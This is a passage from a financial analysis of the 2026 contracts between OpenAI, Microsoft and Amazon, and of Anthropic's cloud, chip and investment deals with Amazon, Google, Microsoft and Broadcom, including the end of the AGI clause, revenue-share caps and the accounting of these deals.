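Amazon had paid all $50 billion by 31 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion conditional portion in the second quarter and the rest after 30 June, and it did not explain why.

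An IPO cannot have forced Amazon to pay, because the contract made that payment due only after a public filing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI's June filing was confidential. The milestone is also a poor explanation for the $13.7 billion, since reaching it would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, unless a redacted phrase in that clause allowed instalments. The $21.3 billion could have been compulsory or voluntary. If a milestone triggered it, that milestone probably wasn't AGI, because OpenAI would have had little reason to keep that achievement secret.

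Amazon may have wanted the shares. In September OpenAI sought new investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $1.25 trillion because fewer investors were interested than it had hoped, and moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Still, Amazon's price was fixed until the end of 2028, so it could have waited to see how OpenAI did before paying. By paying early, Amazon gave OpenAI cash sooner and gave up the chance to back out.

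### Two ways to use AGI in a contract

If the milestone was AGI, Amazon would have paid $35 billion for shares in OpenAI just after it built AGI, at a price agreed months or years earlier. Under the October 2025 terms of Microsoft's AGI clause, by contrast, Microsoft would have lost its revenue share and some of its rights once a panel of experts had verified AGI.

Both terms would have rewarded OpenAI for declaring AGI early. In the two months between the Amazon deal and the April amendment, a single declaration might have let it both stop paying Microsoft and collect from Amazon.

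Amazon would have had little reason to fight a declaration it believed, since the shares would probably have been worth far more than it was paying, but it would have had reason to fight one it doubted. For example, if demand for AI had fallen and OpenAI's shares had lost 40 percent of their value before OpenAI announced that it had reached the milestone, Amazon would have owed $35 billion for shares worth $21 billion. OpenAI would have been most tempted to stretch the definition in a bad year like that, because other investors would have been least willing to provide money.

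The two terms also have opposite effects on OpenAI's mission. In 2019 OpenAI presented its AGI clause as a way to keep AGI out of its commercial agreements. A term that releases money when AGI is reached would not limit those agreements, and it would give another company a larger stake in selling the technology at that point.

### The dispute over selling through Amazon

Under the October terms, OpenAI's API and any API products it developed with other companies had to stay on Azure, but its other products could run on any cloud. OpenAI and Amazon were building a Stateful Runtime Environment for Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace. Amazon could host it only if it did not count as an API product.

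A stateless API keeps no record between requests. The customer's software sends a prompt, the model responds, and the next prompt has to include any earlier context the model still needs. A stateful system stores that context itself. An AI agent that handles insurance claims, for example, could wait three days for a missing document and then resume where it stopped.

On the day of the Amazon deal, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement saying that nothing in their relationship had changed (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft still had its exclusive licence, and its share of OpenAI's revenue covered sales through other clouds. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were also unchanged. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, including any stateless requests that came out of the work with Amazon.

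In October the companies had written of APIs without the word "stateless". Adding the word left room for Amazon's product, but it is hard to separate stateless requests from stateful ones, because a stateful agent sends a model one prompt after another. Amazon would have to send every prompt to Microsoft's machines if each counted as a stateless request, but if none did, OpenAI could avoid the exclusivity by adding memory to any product it wanted to sell.

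In March, after the statement, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI for breach of its exclusive rights, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. Foley notes that Microsoft never sued.

Microsoft would have lost less from Amazon's sales than a supplier normally loses when a customer goes elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft was then paying OpenAI 20 percent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. In a hypothetical case, a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models, which cost $50 to run. If the customer bought on Azure, Microsoft would pay OpenAI $20 and have $30 left after costs. If the customer bought on Amazon and OpenAI received $80 of the $100, Microsoft would still collect $16, its 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue, without running the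 models. It would also benefit slightly as an OpenAI shareholder.

A lawsuit could have done much more damage than the lost sales. If a court had stopped Amazon from selling OpenAI's technology, the collaboration agreement might have collapsed, ending Amazon's promise of $35 billion. That would have hurt Microsoft too, because it owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI. Altman and Satya Nadella negotiated the settlement personally over several weeks, according to a report in The Information that The Decoder cites.

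### The amendment of 27 April 2026

The new agreement was at least the third revision of the partnership since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud |
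| New products | No published rule on timing | First on Azure, with an exception |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20 percent of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | 20 percent through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20 percent of its sales of OpenAI's models on Azure | None |

The announcement ended the AGI clause without mentioning AGI. It says the revenue share now continues "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, inferred from this phrase that the clause had ended. The licence terms support their reading, because they contain a date and no reference to what OpenAI has built.

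OpenAI's products will appear first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft both cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft might therefore keep its priority over a product that Azure can't yet run by promising to build what the product needs, and OpenAI would have to wait. But the companies published no minimum head start, so "first" could mean a day or an hour. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon's Bedrock service had added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 28 April, the day after the amendment, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amazon began a preview of the stateful environment the same day.

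The end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI attracted less attention, but it changes both companies' incentives. When the customer spends $100 on Azure, Microsoft now has $50 left after costs, up from $30, and OpenAI gets nothing directly, at least under the published terms. If the same customer buys through Amazon, OpenAI receives $80 and owes Microsoft $16. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to draw customers away from Azure, and Microsoft has a stronger reason than before to keep them.

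The companies did not say whether Microsoft would still lose its rights to OpenAI's research methods in 2030, or whether there was still a limit on how much computing Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology. They also announced no change to OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

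### The size of the cap

The Information reported in May that OpenAI's payments were capped at $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure. If OpenAI pays 20 percent of its revenue, its payments would reach $38 billion after $190 billion of revenue, or sooner if the cap includes payments from before 2026.

Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* cites an estimate that the $38 billion cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. By that estimate, OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without the cap, which at 20 percent implies $675 billion of revenue. That is a very optimistic forecast for a company that took in $13 billion in 2025. The cap will save OpenAI nothing if its total revenue through 2030 is less than $190 billion.

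The cap may help OpenAI even before it saves any money, because buyers of the company's shares can now treat the revenue share as a debt that has a known maximum size and ends by 2030. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that in June market watchers listed the revenue share among the company's structural problems.

### The new terms in the four outcomes

If OpenAI fails, the revenue share will stop when its sales do, probably long before payments reach the cap. Microsoft could keep using the existing models until 2032 if the licence survives a bankruptcy. The licence would be worth less than an exclusive one, because whoever bought OpenAI's technology from its creditors could sell the same models to Microsoft's competitors.

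The new terms change little for Microsoft if OpenAI is moderately successful. If OpenAI sells $150 billion of services from 2026 to 2030, Microsoft will receive $30 billion, the same as under the October terms without an AGI declaration. Microsoft will also keep the 20 percent it used to pay OpenAI on Azure sales, but some customers will buy from Amazon instead.

Microsoft gave up the most in the scenario where OpenAI makes very large profits. If OpenAI's revenue reaches $675 billion by 2030, Microsoft will collect $38 billion instead of $135 billion. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it might recover $24 billion of the difference through a higher share value, but it would still be $73 billion worse off.

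If OpenAI builds AGI, the comparison depends on when it does so. The table uses invented revenues of $30 billion, $60 billion, $100 billion, $200 billion and $285 billion for 2026 to 2030, which add up to the $675 billion in the estimate. It assumes that the reported cap is correct and counts payments from January 2026.

| When the panel would have verified AGI | Revenue share under the October terms | Revenue share under the April terms |
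|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | $6 billion | $38 billion |
| End of 2027 | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| End of 2028 | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| End of 2029 | $78 billion | $38 billion |
| Not by the end of 2030 | $135 billion | $38 billion |

On these numbers, Microsoft gains from the amendment if AGI would have arrived before the end of 2028 and loses if it would have arrived later. An executive who expected OpenAI to declare AGI soon would have found $38 billion attractive. But Microsoft's agreement to the amendment is weak evidence of what its executives believed, because the revenue share was only one part of the deal, and they may also have expected much slower growth.

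The $38 billion cap on OpenAI's revenue-share payments partly replaces the AGI clause, since both would end the revenue share if OpenAI became extremely successful. Accountants can check whether OpenAI has reached the cap, but no comparable test exists for AGI.

The licence matters more than the revenue share in this outcome. Microsoft may use whatever models OpenAI makes available by 2032, including AGI, but Amazon and Google may sell them too. If AGI arrives after 2032, Microsoft will need a new licence to use it, though it will still own its shares in OpenAI.

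### What dropping the AGI clause changed

Both companies had reasons to want the clause gone. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* said the clause had made AGI "a bargaining chip" and noted that Altman and Nadella did not share a definition of it. The Decoder also reported that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. Such vagueness may be good enough for a research goal, but a court would have struggled to decide a dispute over billions of dollars on that basis.

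Deleting the AGI clause also lets both companies describe the technology more honestly, because no payment between them now depends on whether it counts as AGI. OpenAI still has reason to exaggerate to impress investors and customers, but doing so can no longer free it from payments to Microsoft.

Analysts mostly judged the amendment as a business arrangement. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* suggested that the looser partnership might leave both companies stronger. David Berry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft could now choose the best models from anyone, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers. His colleague Wes Miller thought the change would help distract regulators who worried about lock-in.

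The case for keeping the clause rested on its original purpose. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined the clause working as written. OpenAI's board would build a benign superintelligence, pay the investors their capped return, say "bye" and go back to running the lab for humanity. Levine's joke accurately described what OpenAI had told the public. Once the investors had been paid enough, a board with no duty to them would decide what happened next.

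The AGI clause had already lost most of its effect by April 2026. The October agreement had removed the cap on Microsoft's profits and given it a licence to models built after AGI. A declaration of AGI would still have ended the revenue share, the exclusivity and Microsoft's access to research methods. The April amendment ended the exclusivity at once, without any declaration, so deleting the clause itself took away much less than the two agreements together did.

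The end of the AGI clause did remove the panel of outside experts. When the companies announced the panel in October 2025, TechRadar called it "arguably one of the most important updates" to the contract, because OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own. Despite its weaknesses, the panel would have required people outside OpenAI to examine the company's most capable system and reach a conclusion, which governments and the public could have used for purposes unrelated to Microsoft's payments. It might have been better to keep the panel but stop the payments from depending on its decision, which would also have made its members easier to trust.

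Even without the clause, the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can still halt a release, because that power does not depend on a declaration of AGI. However, OpenAI's board can no longer reduce Microsoft's commercial rights by finding that the technology has become too important for an ordinary licence. It would need Microsoft's agreement to reduce those rights before 2032.

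## Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own non-voting shares in Anthropic, with no limit on their profits. The published parts of their contracts contain no AGI clause. The three companies will pay some of the money they have promised only as Anthropic grows. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend several times as much on their computing services as they have invested. Outsiders learned most of the details from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 and amended repeatedly before its shares began trading on 19 November.

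### From one cloud to three

Amazon and Google first invested in Anthropic in 2023. By the end of 2024, Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, much of it through convertible notes.

Microsoft joined Amazon and Google on 18 November 2025, three weeks after its new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI with other partners. Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and the chip maker Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

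Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in early 2026 because demand for Claude grew faster than it had expected. By May it had signed for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom, which makes AI chips. Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" when it announced its spring funding round.

### Payments owed regardless of use

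The table shows the largest computing contracts, using the latest published figure for each.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
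| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Serious breach, or block by block for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after an initial period |
| Several, including Google | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not published |

Anthropic owes the first three amounts "regardless of actual usage". The Google and Amazon contracts require a true-up, a payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $10 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Losing customers or finding a cheaper supplier would not entitle it to cancel.

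The Google minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later. Sean notes that the two companies had amended their contract through October, which probably explains the increase. Microsoft's $44.9 billion is well above the $30 billion announced in November 2025. Either Anthropic later enlarged the order or the announcement covered only part of it.

If the three minimums were spread evenly over their terms, Anthropic would pay about $34 billion a year, with $16.5 billion going to Google, $11.0 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft. Actual payments will track the delivery of machines, so they will probably be lower at first.

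Totals for Anthropic's computing contracts vary widely. The Information's headline figure is $517 billion for deals made in 11 months (*How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*), while the November filings put computing and infrastructure commitments at about $895 billion. Such totals can combine minimums Anthropic must pay with maximums it may never reach. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) warns that adding up the disclosed amounts would not show how much Anthropic owes regardless of use.

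### The SpaceXAI contracts

Anthropic rents computing capacity built on Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic expects all of it to be running in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. That is more than the three cloud minimums combined, but Anthropic can end these contracts much sooner. Although their terms run into 2029, either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice on all of the capacity at the end of March, it would pay roughly $9 billion for about three more months.

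SpaceXAI can cancel too, and it might want the chips back for its own Grok models. Three months would be very little time to replace that much capacity. A supplier that has sold ten years of computing in advance has little reason to take it away. That security is part of what Anthropic gets in return for its much stricter commitments to Google and Amazon.

### Google's funding and the conflicting totals

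Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic. It also promised more money, which Anthropic can request until December 2030 if it meets revenue targets and conditions concerning certain computing agreements with other companies. The targets apply to revenue over the previous twelve months, and Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the funding tied to it.

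Reports differ on how much Google promised. In June, Fortune (2026) put the total at up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo also found that the contract tied $30 billion to revenue targets. But the October prospectus lists only $20 billion of further funding, and the final prospectus lists $10 billion.

The figures agree if Google had been paying in stages. Anthropic's Series H funding round, which closed in May, included $15 billion that large cloud providers had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). The other $10 billion most likely came from Google.

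| Google's 2026 funding for Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Preferred shares bought under the March agreement | $10 billion |
| Series H, May (inferred) | $10 billion |
| Shares bought alongside the public offering, November | $10 billion |
| Still available, subject to conditions | $10 billion |
| Total | $40 billion |

Google's total investment supports this reading. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts it at about $23 billion before the offering, close to the sum of the first two rows and the $2.55 billion from earlier years. Amazon's $8 billion by 2024, $5 billion in April 2026 and $5 billion in the Series H likewise add up to the $18 billion that Amazon reports having invested.

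The November purchase brought Anthropic less new money than it seemed to, because each dollar Google spent on shares, at the offering price of $83, reduced the funding Anthropic could request later. The chip maker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid half of that early on similar terms. Zinner (2026) calculates in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the two companies together turned $12.5 billion of conditional funding into cash. They were among seven technology companies, including Microsoft, that bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the offering (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has not published the size of Microsoft's stake.

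Sources also disagree on how much Anthropic will pay Google for computing. An earlier press report put it at $200 billion over five years, while the prospectus gives a minimum of $121.3 billion over a little more than seven. Zinner could not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements. The larger figure might include some of the capacity planned for 2028 to 2031, which runs on Google's AI chips (TPUs) but will be bought partly from other suppliers. Anthropic leaves that capacity out of its table of commitments because the price depends on how much is delivered and how it is deployed.

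### Amazon's instalments and ownership cap

In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more later. After the Series H, up to $15 billion remained, in instalments of $5 billion. Anthropic can draw an instalment when the computing capacity covered by its commercial agreements with Amazon reaches a set level. In return, Amazon receives shares up to its ownership cap and interest-free notes for any amount that would exceed the cap.

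Amazon's ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own cap. The caps therefore give Anthropic little protection if either investor wants a larger stake. Amazon and Google may have wanted the caps for their own reasons, such as staying below a level at which regulators or accountants would treat their stakes differently.

Lichtenberg reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the offering, although Amazon had not waived its 12 percent cap. The two percentages are probably based on different share counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of about 13.3 billion existing shares. Anthropic's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion, at $83 a share, implies about 18 billion shares, presumably including those it may have to issue to employees and noteholders. Amazon holds just under 11 percent of those.

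The cap has kept Amazon from converting all its old notes. According to the October prospectus, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of these interest-free loans. They were worth far more than that because Amazon could exchange them for shares at prices set when Anthropic was much smaller. At the end of September, they could be converted into about 1.84 billion shares, at an average price of roughly $3.40. Amazon seems to have received about 300 million of those shares at the public offering. Converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6 percent of outstanding shares and add $128 billion to the value of its holding at the offering price.

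Amazon loses little by waiting to convert its notes. Their value rises with the share price, and until Amazon converts them it remains a lender, whose claim ranks ahead of the shareholders'. It can convert more notes whenever its percentage stake falls, either because Anthropic issues new shares or because Amazon sells some of its own. The cap therefore limits how much of Anthropic Amazon can own at one time but not how much it can earn, whereas the original profit cap at OpenAI limited Microsoft's total return.

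When the notes mature, Anthropic must repay any that Amazon has not converted. Amazon can collect through *set-off*, which means subtracting the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. For example, if Anthropic owed Amazon $1 billion on matured notes and Amazon owed Anthropic $1.2 billion under those agreements, Amazon could keep $1 billion and pay Anthropic $200 million. If Anthropic were insolvent and paying its ordinary lenders 30 cents on the dollar, a lender owed the same $1 billion but without this right would recover $300 million.

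The notes also distort both companies' accounts. Anthropic records them as a debt at their current value, so its reported loss grows as it becomes more valuable. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that this added $94.3 billion to Anthropic's loss in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on its private investments in the same period, mostly from Anthropic. No cash changed hands in either case. On 30 September, Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion.

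### Broadcom's notes for chip rent

Anthropic leases computing equipment directly from Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs but is not a cloud provider. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts the leases at $161.2 billion. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Each quarter, when rent is due, an Anthropic subsidiary can give Broadcom a note instead of a payment, so Anthropic receives no cash from the notes.

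The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion after three years at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. This is expensive borrowing for a company that held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so Anthropic may want the notes mainly as a reserve for a bad year.

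Broadcom gains a sale it might otherwise have lost or had to wait for. But it has to provide the equipment and then depend on Anthropic to pay for it years later, a risk that a supplier paid in cash would avoid. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). For example, if Anthropic asked for a longer lease or a lower rent, it would be negotiating with a company to which it might owe billions of dollars.

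Banks and investors have taken on some of the cost. On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom gave the new company "residual value support", a form of guarantee against the used chips being worth too little. The support matches the portion of the financing from lenders with the first claim on the assets. Broadcom therefore still bears much of the risk that AI chips will lose their value quickly.

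### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the financing agreements it filed with the prospectus, as US rules allow for details a company considers confidential and not material. According to Rijo, the missing details include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's, the price of each group of chips, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Readers can therefore see that Google's funding depends on revenue, but they can't tell how hard the next target is to reach.

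The October filing had 33 exhibits. According to Rijo, they include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but not the three cloud contracts worth $276 billion. Outsiders know those contracts only from Anthropic's summary.

The lack of voting rights also reduces disclosure. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, the sections of a prospectus that list the main owners and their dealings with the company cover only holders of voting shares. They therefore exclude Amazon and Google, which together own 28 percent of Anthropic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, refers in its 2026 filings to a large commitment to "a private company" and does not name Anthropic.

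### How resale is shared and counted

Customers who use Claude through a cloud marketplace have a contract with Anthropic, which pays the cloud provider a fee. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and 44 percent in the first nine months, which implies a share of about 40 percent in the third quarter.

Anthropic has not published the fee for each cloud, but the filings allow a rough estimate. Marketplace sales in the first half were about $7.8 billion, or 48 percent of the $16.28 billion total. Bloomberg, cited by Lichtenberg, reported that fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in that period, so total fees were at least that much. If nearly all of the fees went to the three clouds, the clouds kept at least a third of what their customers paid. Some of the fees may have gone to other kinds of sellers, in which case the clouds kept less.

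The providers get information as well as the fee. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the arrangements give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Google could therefore see what a bank pays for Claude on Google's platform before offering the bank Gemini.

Counting the full price as revenue, as Anthropic does, is called *gross* reporting. US accounting rules allow it for the main provider of a service, and Anthropic considers itself the main provider. A company that only helps someone else make the sale uses *net* reporting and counts just its own share. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider of its models on Azure and reports net, according to Futurum Group, which considers both methods defensible.

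If customers spend $10 billion on a lab's models directly and another $10 billion through a cloud provider, the lab's reported revenue depends on its contract with the provider and on its accounting.

| Treatment of the $10 billion of cloud sales | Lab's total reported revenue |
|---|---|
| Full price counted, fee recorded as an expense (Anthropic) | $20 billion |
| Only the lab's share counted, after a fee of one third | $16.7 billion |
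| Only a 20 percent royalty received (OpenAI on Azure until April 2026) | $12 billion |
| Nothing received (OpenAI on Azure since then) | $10 billion |

The first two rows describe the same business and give the same profit, because gross reporting adds equal amounts to revenue and expenses. In the last two rows, Microsoft also pays to run the models, so OpenAI has lower costs as well as lower revenue. Comparing revenue alone therefore makes Anthropic look larger than it would if both labs counted revenue the same way. On a net basis, Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would have been at most $13.6 billion if the $2.7 billion was all marketplace fees. The correction is much smaller than Anthropic's growth, but it matters to an investor who values both labs at the same multiple of revenue.

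### The contracts in the four outcomes

The table shows what Amazon's and Google's holdings would be worth at different share prices, counting all of Amazon's remaining notes as shares and assuming that neither company invests more.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested so far | $18 billion | $33 billion |
| Shares, including unconverted notes | 3.48 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Average cost per share | About $5 | About $19 |
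| Value at $20 a share | $70 billion | $35 billion |
| Value at $83, the offering price | $289 billion | $147 billion |
| Value at $415 | $1.4 trillion | $735 billion |

If Anthropic fails, the shares will be worth little or nothing. Amazon is somewhat better protected than Google because it is also a lender, through its remaining notes, and has the right of set-off. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding at the end of September. The minimum payments give all three clouds a claim on Anthropic for years of computing it has not used, but, as Zinner notes, Anthropic may not have the money to pay. Broadcom could do worse than any of them if it had accepted notes as rent and also had to cover a fall in the value of the chips.

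Amazon could make a large profit even if Anthropic did only moderately well. If the share price fell to $20, people who bought in the public offering would lose three-quarters of their money, while Amazon's holding would be worth almost four times what it invested. Google would roughly break even on its shares. Both companies would also earn money on computing. If Amazon kept 40 cents of each dollar after costs, the $110 billion minimum would bring it $44 billion over ten years, more than twice its whole investment. It would also collect fees on each sale through its marketplace.

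The investors' gains are not capped, however large Anthropic's profits become. At the offering price, Amazon's holding was already worth 16 times its investment. Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI capped its return at about seven times its investment, before any annual increases. The same multiple of Amazon's investment would be roughly $127 billion. Returns above a cap of that kind would have gone to a charity, whereas at Anthropic they go to shareholders, including the founders and employees, some of whom have pledged to give much of their share away.

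The published contracts would continue unchanged if Anthropic built AGI. No payment depends on a declaration that AGI has been reached, but Anthropic's directors, most of whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, would also have no contractual way to reduce their partners' share of the profits. The directors could refuse to sell the system, but Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments. Anthropic has not published its resale contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether the cloud providers would have a right to offer such a model to their customers.

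### What the milestones reward

| Source of funding | Up to | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Reach revenue targets and meet conditions in other computing agreements |
| Amazon | $15 billion | Reach levels of computing capacity |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Take delivery of AMD's chips and put them to use |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | Rent Broadcom's equipment |

The four sources reward different kinds of growth. Google's targets reward sales even if they are unprofitable, so Anthropic could move closer to a revenue target by cutting prices enough to win customers at a loss. If the targets use reported revenue, marketplace sales would count in full, including the cloud provider's share.

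Amazon pays its instalments as Anthropic adds computing capacity, whether or not customers need it. When Anthropic expands, Amazon gains by selling it more computing and by receiving more shares. Amazon also partly controls the timing, because it builds the data centres. If they are late, Anthropic gets both the machines and the money later. AMD's and Broadcom's terms are similar, but they favour one company's hardware.

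A revenue target discourages caution most when the lab is on course to exceed it only narrowly. Suppose the target is $60 billion over twelve months and Anthropic is on course for $63 billion. Its directors are considering whether to delay a new model by three months for further testing, which would cost $5 billion in sales. The delay would also leave Anthropic $2 billion short of the target, allowing Google to defer its $10 billion in funding. A delay that cost only $2 billion in sales would not affect the funding.

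Unlike the lost sales, the deferred $10 billion would have been in exchange for shares, which Anthropic might be able to sell to someone else, perhaps at a better price. The public offering has made this pressure much weaker. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, on top of the $131.9 billion it already had. Google, Amazon and AMD can still withhold $27.5 billion, about 11 percent of that total. This funding would matter more if Anthropic had spent most of its cash and its share price had fallen, but then it would probably also have trouble reaching the revenue targets.

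## Who bears the risk if a lab's revenue falls or it slows down, 2026

Anthropic has promised to pay for years of computing, but most of its customers can leave at short notice. If they did, Anthropic would suffer first, but its cloud providers would suffer too, because they now earn large sums from the labs and own shares whose value depends on the labs' growth.

### What the labs are worth to their providers

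Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year ending in June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). The sum includes OpenAI's revenue share and its computing bills. It was about 7 percent of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion (*Form 10-K*, 2026). In the following three months, OpenAI's $10 billion made up about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. Bishop notes that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and its own devices.

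OpenAI matters far more to Microsoft's AI business than to Microsoft as a whole. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes its figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. The figure is plausible, since Microsoft told investors that its AI business had passed an annual rate of $37 billion in the quarter to March 2026, and $24.1 billion is about 65 percent of that.

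OpenAI also accounts for much of Microsoft's commercial backlog, the orders customers have signed but Microsoft has yet to deliver. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that about 45 percent of the $625 billion backlog came from OpenAI. That is roughly $280 billion from a customer that lost money in 2025. By June the backlog had grown to $678 billion, with an average duration of about 2.3 years.

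As of June, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centres, with terms of up to 20 years. Many of these leases will outlast the orders in its backlog, and Microsoft will owe the rent even if OpenAI buys less. However, some leases depend on conditions that the landlords or builders may not meet, and the buildings will serve many customers besides OpenAI.

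OpenAI depends more on Microsoft than Microsoft does on OpenAI. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products, went to Microsoft in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Losing Azure could have left OpenAI without most of the machines that ran ChatGPT, while losing OpenAI would reduce Microsoft's revenue by about a tenth.

### Profits from rising valuations

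The providers also record profits when the labs become more valuable. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Of this, $12.3 billion came from marking up its holding after other investors paid a higher price for Anthropic's shares. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon would have to record losses in the same way. Google's gains are harder to isolate because Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its filings.

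Microsoft's profit for the quarter to June 2026 also benefited from its stakes in both labs, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft Profit Jumps 31% to $35.8 Billion as AI, Cloud Drive Growth* (2026). But Microsoft accounts for OpenAI by the *equity method*, so it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses and ignores most changes in the share price. On this basis, it recorded a net loss of $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and a net gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The gain came mainly from OpenAI's recapitalisation.

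In June 2026, Microsoft carried all its equity-method investments on its books at a combined $12.0 billion, although it had valued its OpenAI stake alone at about $135 billion eight months earlier. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would therefore report a loss of at most about $12 billion on the shares, while its own shareholders would lose a stake they thought was worth about ten times as much. Amazon would report almost all of its loss if Anthropic collapsed.

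### Vendor financing

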